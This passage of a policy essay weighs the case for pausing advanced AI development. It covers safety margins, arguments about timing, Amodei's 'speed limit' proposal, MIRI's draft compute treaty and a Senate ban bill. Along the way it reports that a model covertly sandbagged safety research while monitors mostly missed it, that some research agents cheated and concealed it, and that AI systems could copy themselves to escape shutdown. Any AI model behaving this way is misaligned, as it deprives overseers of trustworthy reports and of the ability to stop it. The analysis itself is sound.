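Crossing the threshold could be irreversible because nobody can shut the system down. OpenAI could stop its agents in July because the models directing them ran on its own machines. To survive a shutdown, a system would have to copy itself to computers that its developer didn't control. The largest models need a lot of specialised chips, most of them in big data centres that a power company can cut off. The system would therefore also have to hide very well, or persuade or pay people to protect it. Few systems below the threshold could manage this for long, so this kind of irreversibility depends on premise 3.

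A developer also can't recall a model once its weights, the file of parameters that training produces, have been published or stolen, because it can't delete other people's copies. This is true even if the model doesn't resist and has no aims at all. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection. Governments could still restrict the chips needed to run many copies, though that gets harder as chips improve.

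Knowledge of how to build AI models also spreads. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If every company deleted its most dangerous model tomorrow, the people who built those models would still know how to rebuild them.

The remaining possibility is that the off switch works but society can't do without the system. A government could ban lorries tomorrow, but city shops would soon run out of food. Armies and companies may come to depend on AI to the same degree, partly because any that gave it up alone would fall behind their rivals. Dependence can often be undone if there is time and a substitute. Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's imported gas in 2021 and about 15% in 2023, after an expensive search for other suppliers. The substitute for AI would be people who could still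 do the work, and a software company that had trained no programmers for ten years would have few of them.

Weights are already spreading and dependence on AI is already growing, while AI is still well below the threshold. Neither is a catastrophe at this stage, but both make a later halt harder. A widely copied model just below the threshold, for instance, would give many developers a head start on building one above it. Governments could reduce these risks without pausing training. They could require developers to guard their weights, and require hospitals and power grid operators to practise working without AI. An opponent of a pause can therefore take irreversibility seriously and still prefer such measures, though they would be little help against a system that nobody could shut down.

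### How large a safety margin should be

If nobody can undo a crossing, developers have to stop before the threshold, but they can't aim for it exactly because they mostly find out what a model can do by testing it after training. The tests can also miss abilities that better software later brings out, as happened with Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. A company that promised to stop at the threshold might discover only afterwards that it had passed it.

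The more uncertainty there is about where the threshold lies and how much the next models will improve, the further below it a developer has to stop. On a hypothetical scale of ability, the best guess for the threshold is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so there is about a two-in-three chance that it lies between 90 and 110. The next generation of models is expected to add about 15 points, with a standard deviation of 5. If both uncertainties follow bell curves and are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. A developer that wants less than a 1% chance of crossing needs a margin of about 2.33 times that, or 26 points, on top of the expected 15. It should therefore start training the next generation only if its current models are at 59 or below. A developer willing to accept a 10% chance could start from 71.

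Smaller steps need a smaller margin. If the developer tested its model repeatedly during training, so that each step added only 3 points with a standard deviation of 1, it could start a step from as high as 74 and still keep to the 1% limit. An intelligence explosion would require a larger margin, because the model's ability might rise a long way before anyone had time to test it.

The same calculation can set too strict a limit when the threshold is very uncertain. If the standard deviation for the threshold is 20 instead of 10, the highest starting level for a 15-point step falls from 59 to 37. If it is 40, the level falls below zero, so developers could not train any model. Someone who widens the margin in response to every new doubt will never find a level low enough. That reasoning would have forbidden GPT-4 and all its predecessors, and it would also apply to any other technology whose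 worst case nobody can rule out.

A safety margin based on uncertainty about AI has to take account of evidence that narrows the uncertainty. People have used models stronger than GPT-4 for years without losing control of the world, so the threshold almost certainly wasn't at GPT-4. That evidence still counts for something, though it can go out of date. More chips or more dependence on AI could lower the threshold, so a model that people can contain now might be beyond their control in five years.

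No safety margin reduces the risk to zero, so advocates of one have to say how much risk they would accept. They also have to weigh the harm a delay would do, some of which is irreversible too, such as the deaths of people doctors would have saved with better AI.

Aircraft designers face a milder version of this problem. Aviation rules require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. This small margin is enough because engineers know a lot about metal and weather, and because manufacturers test wings at loads far beyond those they should meet in flight. Nobody can safely push an AI system past the threshold to see where control fails, so a margin for AI has to be wider. Advocates of a wider margin should still be able to name the test results or years of safe use that would persuade them to raise the stopping line.

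## When to stop, and how long to wait

People who accept the threshold and the need for a safety margin below it still disagree about when to stop. Some would stop now. Others would first let AI become almost as capable as people, so that it can help make its successors safe. A third group would continue until an agreed test shows that danger is close. The choice depends partly on how quickly governments could halt development and partly on what people and AI systems would do with the extra time.

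### Stopping now

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argued briefly in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. Her main reason is that a pause can't take effect the moment people want it, so if governments start arranging one only when models look dangerous, it will come some time later. Nobody can tell how dangerous the newest models are, either, and by the time everyone is sure, it will be very late to start. She also thinks one pause would make another more likely. Many people don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible, and a successful one would prove them wrong and leave the arrangements for another in place.

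Michael Dickens, who writes about AI policy, agreed and gave reasons why stopping at human level would be harder. AI that can do most people's jobs will be worth a fortune, so companies will lobby harder to keep developing it. AI that can speed up safety research will also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Research will also be easier to hide if one person with a good model can do what once took a team of experts. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work at the last minute will have to weigh a certain loss of profit from stopping against a possible catastrophe from continuing, and Dickens doubts that anyone would judge the risk fairly under that pressure. By then, AI may also have changed society so much that today's plans no longer apply.

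The financial pressure is already growing. Anthropic went public in November, and its shares fell below their offering price within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026). Its executives would now have to explain a long halt to anxious shareholders.

Dickens himself offers the counterpoint that many people already dislike AI and will dislike it much more if it takes their jobs. Their anger might create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes it will, but he doesn't think this possibility is a reason to wait.

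Grace's claim that practice helps is plausible but not certain. Governments learned to develop vaccines quickly during the Covid-19 pandemic, but the experience also turned many people against lockdowns. Pausing AI training would disrupt daily life far less than lockdowns did, so it might provoke less backlash. But if the pause seemed pointless, opponents would cite it as a reason not to pause again.

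Events in 2026 also suggest that a frightened government can act faster than Grace expects, since the Trump administration's restrictions led Anthropic to disable two models. But those restrictions applied to using the models, and the company could keep developing new ones. Halting only releases could make things worse, because outsiders could no longer test systems that the company was still using and improving in private. Stopping now could mean no new releases, no larger training runs or no capabilities research at all, and neither Grace nor Dickens chooses among these.

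### Stopping just below human level

The main argument for a later stop is that researchers would have more capable models to study and to use as assistants during the pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, favours a version of this in many of the cases he considers. He calls it "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers would move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

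Some people also think a pause can be used only once. This is nearly true for a company acting alone. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that uses up its lead this year won't have one next year. It is less clear why an international pause could be used only once.

Stopping late leaves little room for error, because a system just short of human level overall could already be far better than people at hacking. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If his timing is right, that danger could arrive between March and September 2027, quite possibly before AI matches people at everything.

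### Stopping on a trigger

A conditional pause begins when a model reaches a set level of ability, rather than on a set date. Regulators test each model for particular abilities, and if it reaches that level, development must stop until the developer shows that the associated risk won't arise. One proposed trigger is a model that can do 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to new computers and surviving there, with 80% reliability. Supporters expect this approach to win over more people, because most would agree not to build a system that is clearly very dangerous, and nobody has to give anything up yet. They also expect political will to grow as evidence of danger accumulates.

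The level at which to stop matters a great deal. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete ten steps only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). That leaves a seemingly comfortable margin with one agent, but roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in OpenAI's July incident. If that many each tried the ten steps once, about 130 would succeed on average.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would apply the idea internationally, with the United States and China among its members. Once AI came too close to escaping control, members would halt any potentially unsafe training. A developer could continue if it persuaded a regulator that the chance of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year. The treaty's proponents say this is the standard for nuclear reactors.

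Nobody could demonstrate such a low risk by testing alone. It would take about 150,000 years of safe operation, added up over many systems, to be 95% confident of meeting the limit. Nuclear engineers can instead calculate how likely each pump and valve is to fail. AI developers have no comparable analysis of a neural network, so in practice a regulator would have to accept weaker evidence or keep the pause indefinitely.

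The effect of a trigger also depends on the response attached to it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged meeting its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The company did not stop developing AI. A few weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei announced a set of much smaller restraints and asked Congress to impose stronger ones on everyone.

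### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he expects great benefits from it. He also believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He would instead require a delay before each new model is used to help build the next.

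His proposed law has five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and outsiders would test and audit their work. Evaluators embedded in the companies would monitor them. A speed limit would prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Fifth, the government could control the pace of frontier development by blocking risky training. He wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

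Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is voluntarily adopting a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

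In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations of models brought AI to the point of no return, he reasons, a 14-day wait for each would postpone disaster by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its rivals do.

Even 84 days is generous, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that no progress occurs during the wait. Anthropic's staff and its older models could keep working on the next generation. If a new model makes research s times as fast, a wait of W days delays the next generation by only

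W(1 − 1/s)

days. A model that doubles the speed of research (s = 2) would make a 14-day wait cost seven days, and six such waits would cost six weeks. The longer wait of 60 to 90 days would cost 30 to 45 days each time, or six to nine months over six generations. In September Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two, so his own proposal would probably fall short unless the agency extended the waits.

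Waiting also gives researchers time to discover what is wrong with a model before it influences its successors, a benefit this calculation leaves out. OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing in July, so even a 14-day wait could have helped. A wait that short would do little about faults that take months to find, such as the January break-in that Anthropic's staff discovered in August.

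### How much AI helps with safety research

The case for a late stop assumes that more capable AI would be more useful for making AI safe. The best evidence for this assumption comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers assigned ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users and obeying disguised harmful requests, to agents powered by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model and shared the results before trying again.

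For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't do well by neglecting any benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model noticeably less capable.

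The agents reduced all ten failures, and their methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the researchers' ideas on all seven failures for which they had offered any, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

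The comparison was uneven because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore present the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks and refine what the agents find. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and some of the agents that cheated hid how they had broken the rules.

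Every one of these problems came with a score that a program could calculate, but much of alignment research has no such score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring success in the field "enormously challenging", even though researchers can now count many common failures. A pause would be meant to answer whether a system that nobody can stop would behave well, and no benchmark can show that.

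For problems like this, researchers have to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. On Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* test, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The test has only 92 pairs of safety proposals, so the 60% has a margin of error of about ten points, and the model may have done little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. The test is too small to show that models are getting worse, but it gives no sign that this kind of judgement improves as models get better at mathematics and programming.

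*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger study, found a similar weakness. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the work that human researchers in the same four areas of AI went on to do. The agents were fairly good at finding the directions people were pursuing but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals unlike any human paper did worst, which suggests that the agents weren't simply seeing opportunities that people had missed.

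AI may also do safety work badly on purpose. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave Astra matched coding tasks. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI called the tasks capabilities research and about 10% when it called them safety research. Astra didn't disclose that it was doing less, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

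The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Many of the tasks involved work like teaching models to evade monitors, which OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse openly. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company couldn't find the exact cause. Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

That comparison is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for better assistants. A more capable model can be less trustworthy at the work that matters most during a pause, and its poor work is harder to detect because no simple score measures it. Today's models can already help with failures that researchers know how to measure. Researchers could use that help if a pause began now, and waiting might add less than supporters of a late stop assume. Those supporters can still reply that a future model might acquire good judgement, and that Astra's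 fault may be as fixable as the ten that Chen and colleagues studied.

### Bostrom's model of waiting

How long a pause should last depends on how much harm waiting does. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that went well might cure nearly all the diseases that kill them. He considers only people alive now, and asks what would give them the longest lives.

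His simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. An average person now has about 40 years left. If superintelligence reversed ageing and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. With a chance x that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer life on average if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

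which is true for any x below about 97%.

The main model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets people delay launch while safety research reduces the risk, instead of limiting them to launching now or never. Delay helps as long as the risk of a catastrophic launch falls quickly enough to make up for the people who die in the meantime. The paper's tables include these results.

| Yearly fall in AI risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
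|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8.2 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when progress is moderate. When progress is very slow, launching early is usually better because waiting gains so little. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough because the risk soon becomes small.

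The results are sensitive to what people value. If the risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year, the best wait is 8.1 months. It rises to 2.6 years if people care 3% less about each successive year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch at once. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

### Carlsmith's reply

One of those numbers, the yearly death rate, makes a large difference. Bostrom gives everyone a constant risk of death, so an average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. Carlsmith uses the actual figure of about 0.75%, or roughly 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. The two figures differ because death rates rise with age. Someone with 40 years left is unlikely to die next year and much more likely to die in 35 years. A constant rate moves many of those later deaths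 into the first few years, so it overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would cut the risk to 18%. A person alive today has an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch. If everyone waits, that person has to survive the year and then the launch, with a probability of

0.9925 × 0.82 ≈ 81.4%.

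Waiting is better. But with Bostrom's death rate the result is 0.975 × 0.82, or just under 80%, so waiting the full year is very slightly worse. This is why the best wait in his model is only 8.1 months in that case.

As a rule of thumb, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk r by more than about d(1 − r), where d is the yearly risk people face while they wait. At a 20% AI risk and a 0.75% death rate, research would have to cut the AI risk by at least 0.6 percentage points a year. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, because researchers could start with the simplest improvements.

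He also thinks that counting only people alive today is a "morally glaring omission". In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that counting only these people isn't the view he would endorse all things considered, only a possible part of a more plausible one.

If future generations count, the risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. People who die during a pause miss a future that humanity can still reach. Carlsmith puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. In the example above, humanity's chance of reaching a good future rises from 80% to 81.9%, and another year would be worthwhile even if it cut the AI risk by only 0.08 percentage points.

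The results of Bostrom's model depend heavily on these rates. Each case below starts with a 20% AI risk that falls by a tenth every year.

| Yearly risk while waiting | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, Bostrom's rate for people alive today | 8 months | 18.6% |
| 0.75%, the actual death rate | 11 years | 6% |
| 0.1%, Carlsmith's rate for humanity as a whole | 29 years | 0.9% |
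| 1%, the same if other dangers became ten times worse | 8 years | 8.7% |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because people alive today would age during the wait and die at a higher rate. But it doesn't depend on giving weight to future generations. Some people reject giving them weight because there could be so many future people that everyone alive now would hardly count. They could still accept a pause of several years for their own sake and their families'.

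The 29-year figure is less certain. It depends on safety research continuing to remove a tenth of the remaining risk for three decades, though the easy discoveries will probably come first. It also depends on other dangers staying constant. Carlsmith doubts this second assumption most, because AI already makes biological weapons easier to develop and defences may not keep up. He notes that this is a reason to pause earlier, before the models that create the danger are widely available.

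Both approaches imply that some risk is worth taking. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* considers humanity as a whole and finds that taking a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take more risk. Carlsmith warns advocates of a pause against acting as if it were worthwhile however low the risk. On the figures above, the best wait for humanity would be about seven months if the starting risk were 1% instead of 20%.

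### What could continue during a pause

A pause meant to make time for alignment research has to allow that research to continue. Carlsmith criticises plans that would stop everything, because alignment researchers need AI systems to study. He would also permit harmless applications and create a way to approve new systems that developers had shown to be safe.

Aguirre would give up AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability, but keep those that lack at least one of these, which he calls "Tool AI". A program that designs proteins could be superhuman under this proposal because it does little else, and a general assistant can be useful without acting on its own for days. Carlsmith suspects that people would have to give up more of AI's benefits than Aguirre hopes.

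If Aguirre is right, his tools would also make a longer pause worthwhile. If they helped doctors cut the yearly death rate from 0.75% to 0.5%, the best wait for people alive today would rise from about 11 years to nearly 16 in the example with a 20% starting risk. Bostrom agrees that medical progress without superintelligence would justify waiting longer.

However, Tool AI fits badly with the plan to have AI do the safety research. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment worked alone for up to two days, could search a whole scientific literature and wrote their own code. They combined all three properties that Aguirre would keep apart. A pause on his terms would have to either exempt such agents under close supervision or leave most alignment research to people. Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on people the most. According to Bostrom, they suggest that a team of genetically engineered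 geniuses guide the eventual transition to superintelligence, which would require waiting for those geniuses to grow up.

### What evidence would end it

Many advocates set a very high standard for resuming, such as a formal proof of safety or a broad scientific consensus. Waiting to meet such a standard can do harm. If the risk from AI began at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, it would take about 87 years to reach 0.002%, the treaty's limit for a single year. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then, and humanity would have faced other dangers in the meantime.

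Carlsmith would replace the single decision to resume with a series of smaller ones. Before each new level of capability, a developer would have to make a detailed case that it could proceed safely, and a neutral third party would have to certify that case, much as regulators do for airliners and nuclear plants. The standard could change with circumstances. If a secret project were about to overtake the approved ones, for instance, regulators might accept a weaker case from a careful developer.

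The failures of 2026 suggest what such a case should contain. A developer could have outside testers hide misbehaving agents among its own, and show that its monitors caught nearly all of them within minutes. It could show that its models work as hard on safety research as on anything else, even when they see no sign that anyone is checking. It could rerun the simulation in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, along with new simulations its engineers had never seen, and show that the rate had fallen close to zero. Passing these tests would justify one more step up in capability, followed by another round of tests, but not a jump to superintelligence.

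Regulators would also need to know how fast the risk was falling, since Bostrom's and Carlsmith's calculations both depend on it. Nobody can measure that rate directly. Researchers could track the best available signs, such as how often new kinds of failure appear and how long they go unnoticed, but reasonable people could look at the same record and disagree about whether another year would cut the risk by two percentage points or by almost nothing.

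A pause needs a rule for what happens if safety research stalls. With no progress, launching the AI immediately is the better choice in Bostrom's basic model even at a 95% risk of killing everyone, while never launching is better at 99%. If people value each successive year 3% less than the one before, never launching becomes the better choice at a 50% risk. Few governments would accept either risk, so if research stalled, the pause would probably last as long as they could enforce it.

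## Whether a limit could be agreed and enforced, and what it would risk

Premise 7 is that governments can bring about a halt and that its benefits would outweigh its harms. The most common objection is that the United States and China are in a race and that neither will stop while the other might continue.

### Why the race may not be a prisoner's dilemma

The objection treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. So both defect, though both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith thinks the race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter should wait for the stag if he expects the other to wait, and go after a hare if he doesn't.

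In his example, a country puts the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first and at 60% if its rival does. If neither rushes, safety research has time to lower the eventual risk to 10%. A country that rushed while its rival held back would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction in exchange for a better chance of leading the world afterwards.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the country cares who leads, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose it values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to win. The country can then expect the following values:

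| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country goes slowly | 0.9 × 70 = 63 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 16)/2 = 33 |

With these numbers, the country should do whatever its rival does. Going slowly is the better choice as long as the rival is more than about 57% likely to go slowly too. Inspections might be enough to sustain an agreement if they kept each side's confidence in the other above that level.

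Carlsmith points out that the incentives could favor going slowly even more strongly. The figure of 33 is based on the assumption that only the winner's system matters. If both countries' systems were dangerous and their risks were independent, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, and rushing when the rival also rushed would be worth only 14. Going slowly would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

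If a country thinks life under its rival would be no better than extinction, a rival-led world is worth 0 to it and a shared one perhaps 50. Going slowly together is then worth 45 and rushing alone is worth 50, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government that doesn't believe in the risk is harder to deal with, because it has no reason to want an agreement. President Trump may lead such a government. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

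In a stag hunt, where both sides do best by cooperating but each will cooperate only if it expects the other to, pessimism about the other side can be self-fulfilling. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks people who think they might build a machine that turns the world into a paradise but consider it delusional to try to coordinate a lot of people. To show what people can do when they are frightened enough, Carlsmith repeats Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. But the Allies were fighting their enemies, whereas a pause would require the United States and China to trust each other's inspectors.

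### From a level of ability to a limit on compute

Inspectors need a rule they can apply before anyone builds the forbidden system. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they propose limiting compute instead. S. 2938, a 2025 US Senate bill, also uses compute in place of ability. According to Congress Docket's summary, it describes superintelligence by its abilities but defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Congress could later approve a different definition proposed by the Secretary of Energy.

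An inspector who knows how many chips a site has, and how long it has had them, can work out the largest model it could have trained. If a developer runs n chips that can each do f operations a second, and uses a share u of that capacity for T seconds, the training run takes n × f × u × T operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Sixteen H100s working at half capacity take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

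Such a rule does not cover any ability a model gains without further training. Astra, for example, got better at the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when it was run with better software around it.

### The treaty drafted at MIRI

Scher and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a full treaty of 15 articles. It would begin with the United States and China and then bring in nearly every other country. Its central provisions are four limits.

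| What the treaty covers | Level | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Smaller training runs | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve them in writing, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Clusters of chips | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Owners must keep them in declared, monitored buildings |

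People could keep using existing models. The treaty would limit further training because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and many of their developers had published the weights. Nobody can recall published weights, but governments could stop people from improving the models much. The treaty's technical body could also grant exemptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

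Each country would have 120 days to find its large clusters, register them and move them into declared buildings. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. In the data centres, inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. The International Atomic Energy Agency already watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras.

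The treaty would also ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

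Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, member countries could use cyberattacks or military strikes to destroy AI hardware, including in countries that had never signed. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before leaving. Few governments would do that willingly. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a nuclear bomb, despite sanctions.

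The draft is weakest on surprise inspections. These need the consensus of an executive council made up, at first, of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues would also have each country's intelligence services monitor the other, which helps with detection. But if American spies found a secret data centre in China and diplomacy failed, the remaining option would be to attack a nuclear power. The draft's claim that members won't regard such attacks as provocation is hard to believe.

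Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors propose relying on the threat of sabotage alone. Countries would hold back because they expected rivals to disable any project that got too far ahead. Carlsmith finds this "dangerously unstable", partly because a country that learned to protect its data centres could then race freely.

Part of the treaty is also out of date. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they thought it was enough to police training, because it wasn't obvious that people could bring superintelligence much closer just by running existing models. In 2026 METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. A treaty signed now would have to control what people do with existing models as well, which Scher and colleagues warned would take more invasive measures. Their argument against waiting has partly come true, which strengthens their case for urgency but makes their draft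 inadequate.

### How a small project catches up

The treaty includes a research ban because limits on compute wear out. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. Suppose a leader stops, and a rival with a fraction f of the leader's compute starts with equally good methods and keeps improving them. If the halving time is h months, the rival catches up after

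h × log₂(1/f)

months. A rival with a tenth of the compute needs the requirement to fall tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings, or 27 months. A rival with a hundredth needs 6.6 halvings, or 53 months.

These dates are uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, and the models they studied were built before AI did much AI research. If AI assistance doubled the pace, the halving time would fall to four months.

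| Halving time | Rival with 10% of the leader's compute | Rival with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |

Carlsmith expects AI progress to slow if a pause leaves fewer people working on capabilities, with fewer chips for experiments, but automated researchers could speed it up.

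The same trend would undermine the treaty's limits. If research continued unchecked at the historical rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no approval, would match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. The smallest cluster that needs monitoring would shrink from 16 chips to one in under three years. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

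A secret project might not need better methods to break the limit. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. On their assumptions about how fast the chips run, 1,000 of them would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days and reach about 3 × 10^25 in a year. That is more than Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, but less than a third of the 10^26 operations that S. 2938 uses to mark an advanced system. The project would become a serious threat only if it also improved its methods for several years.

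States have kept bigger secrets than a breach of an AI limit would be. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme for years after it signed the convention banning such weapons, and the convention had no effective means of verification.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks that by controlling compute and tightening the limits as methods improved, a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer. He is much more doubtful that a coalition could have this confidence for decades, so the best waits of 11 and 29 years in the calculations based on his death rates may be longer than anyone could enforce. But in those calculations, the early years of waiting reduce the risk most, and they are also the easiest to enforce.

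Restarting could be harder than stopping. Before an American company resumed development, it would have to convince an international body that its next model was safe, and the evidence would probably include its most valuable secrets. If some of the body's staff were Chinese, the US government would assume that the secrets would leak, perhaps to a hidden project that could use them straight away. A national regulator can hire staff whom every company trusts, but Carlsmith doubts that rival states could find staff they all trust. The states could share all their methods openly, which would end the leading country's advantage, or they could agree to stop first and settle the terms of resuming later.

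### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

No government had adopted anything close to MIRI's treaty by December 2026. In the United States, Axios described Sanders as the first prominent politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Casar released the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently. According to their summary, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes AI that merely matches people. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

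After that, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor the most capable systems for as long as they existed, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through agreements, work with allies and export controls.

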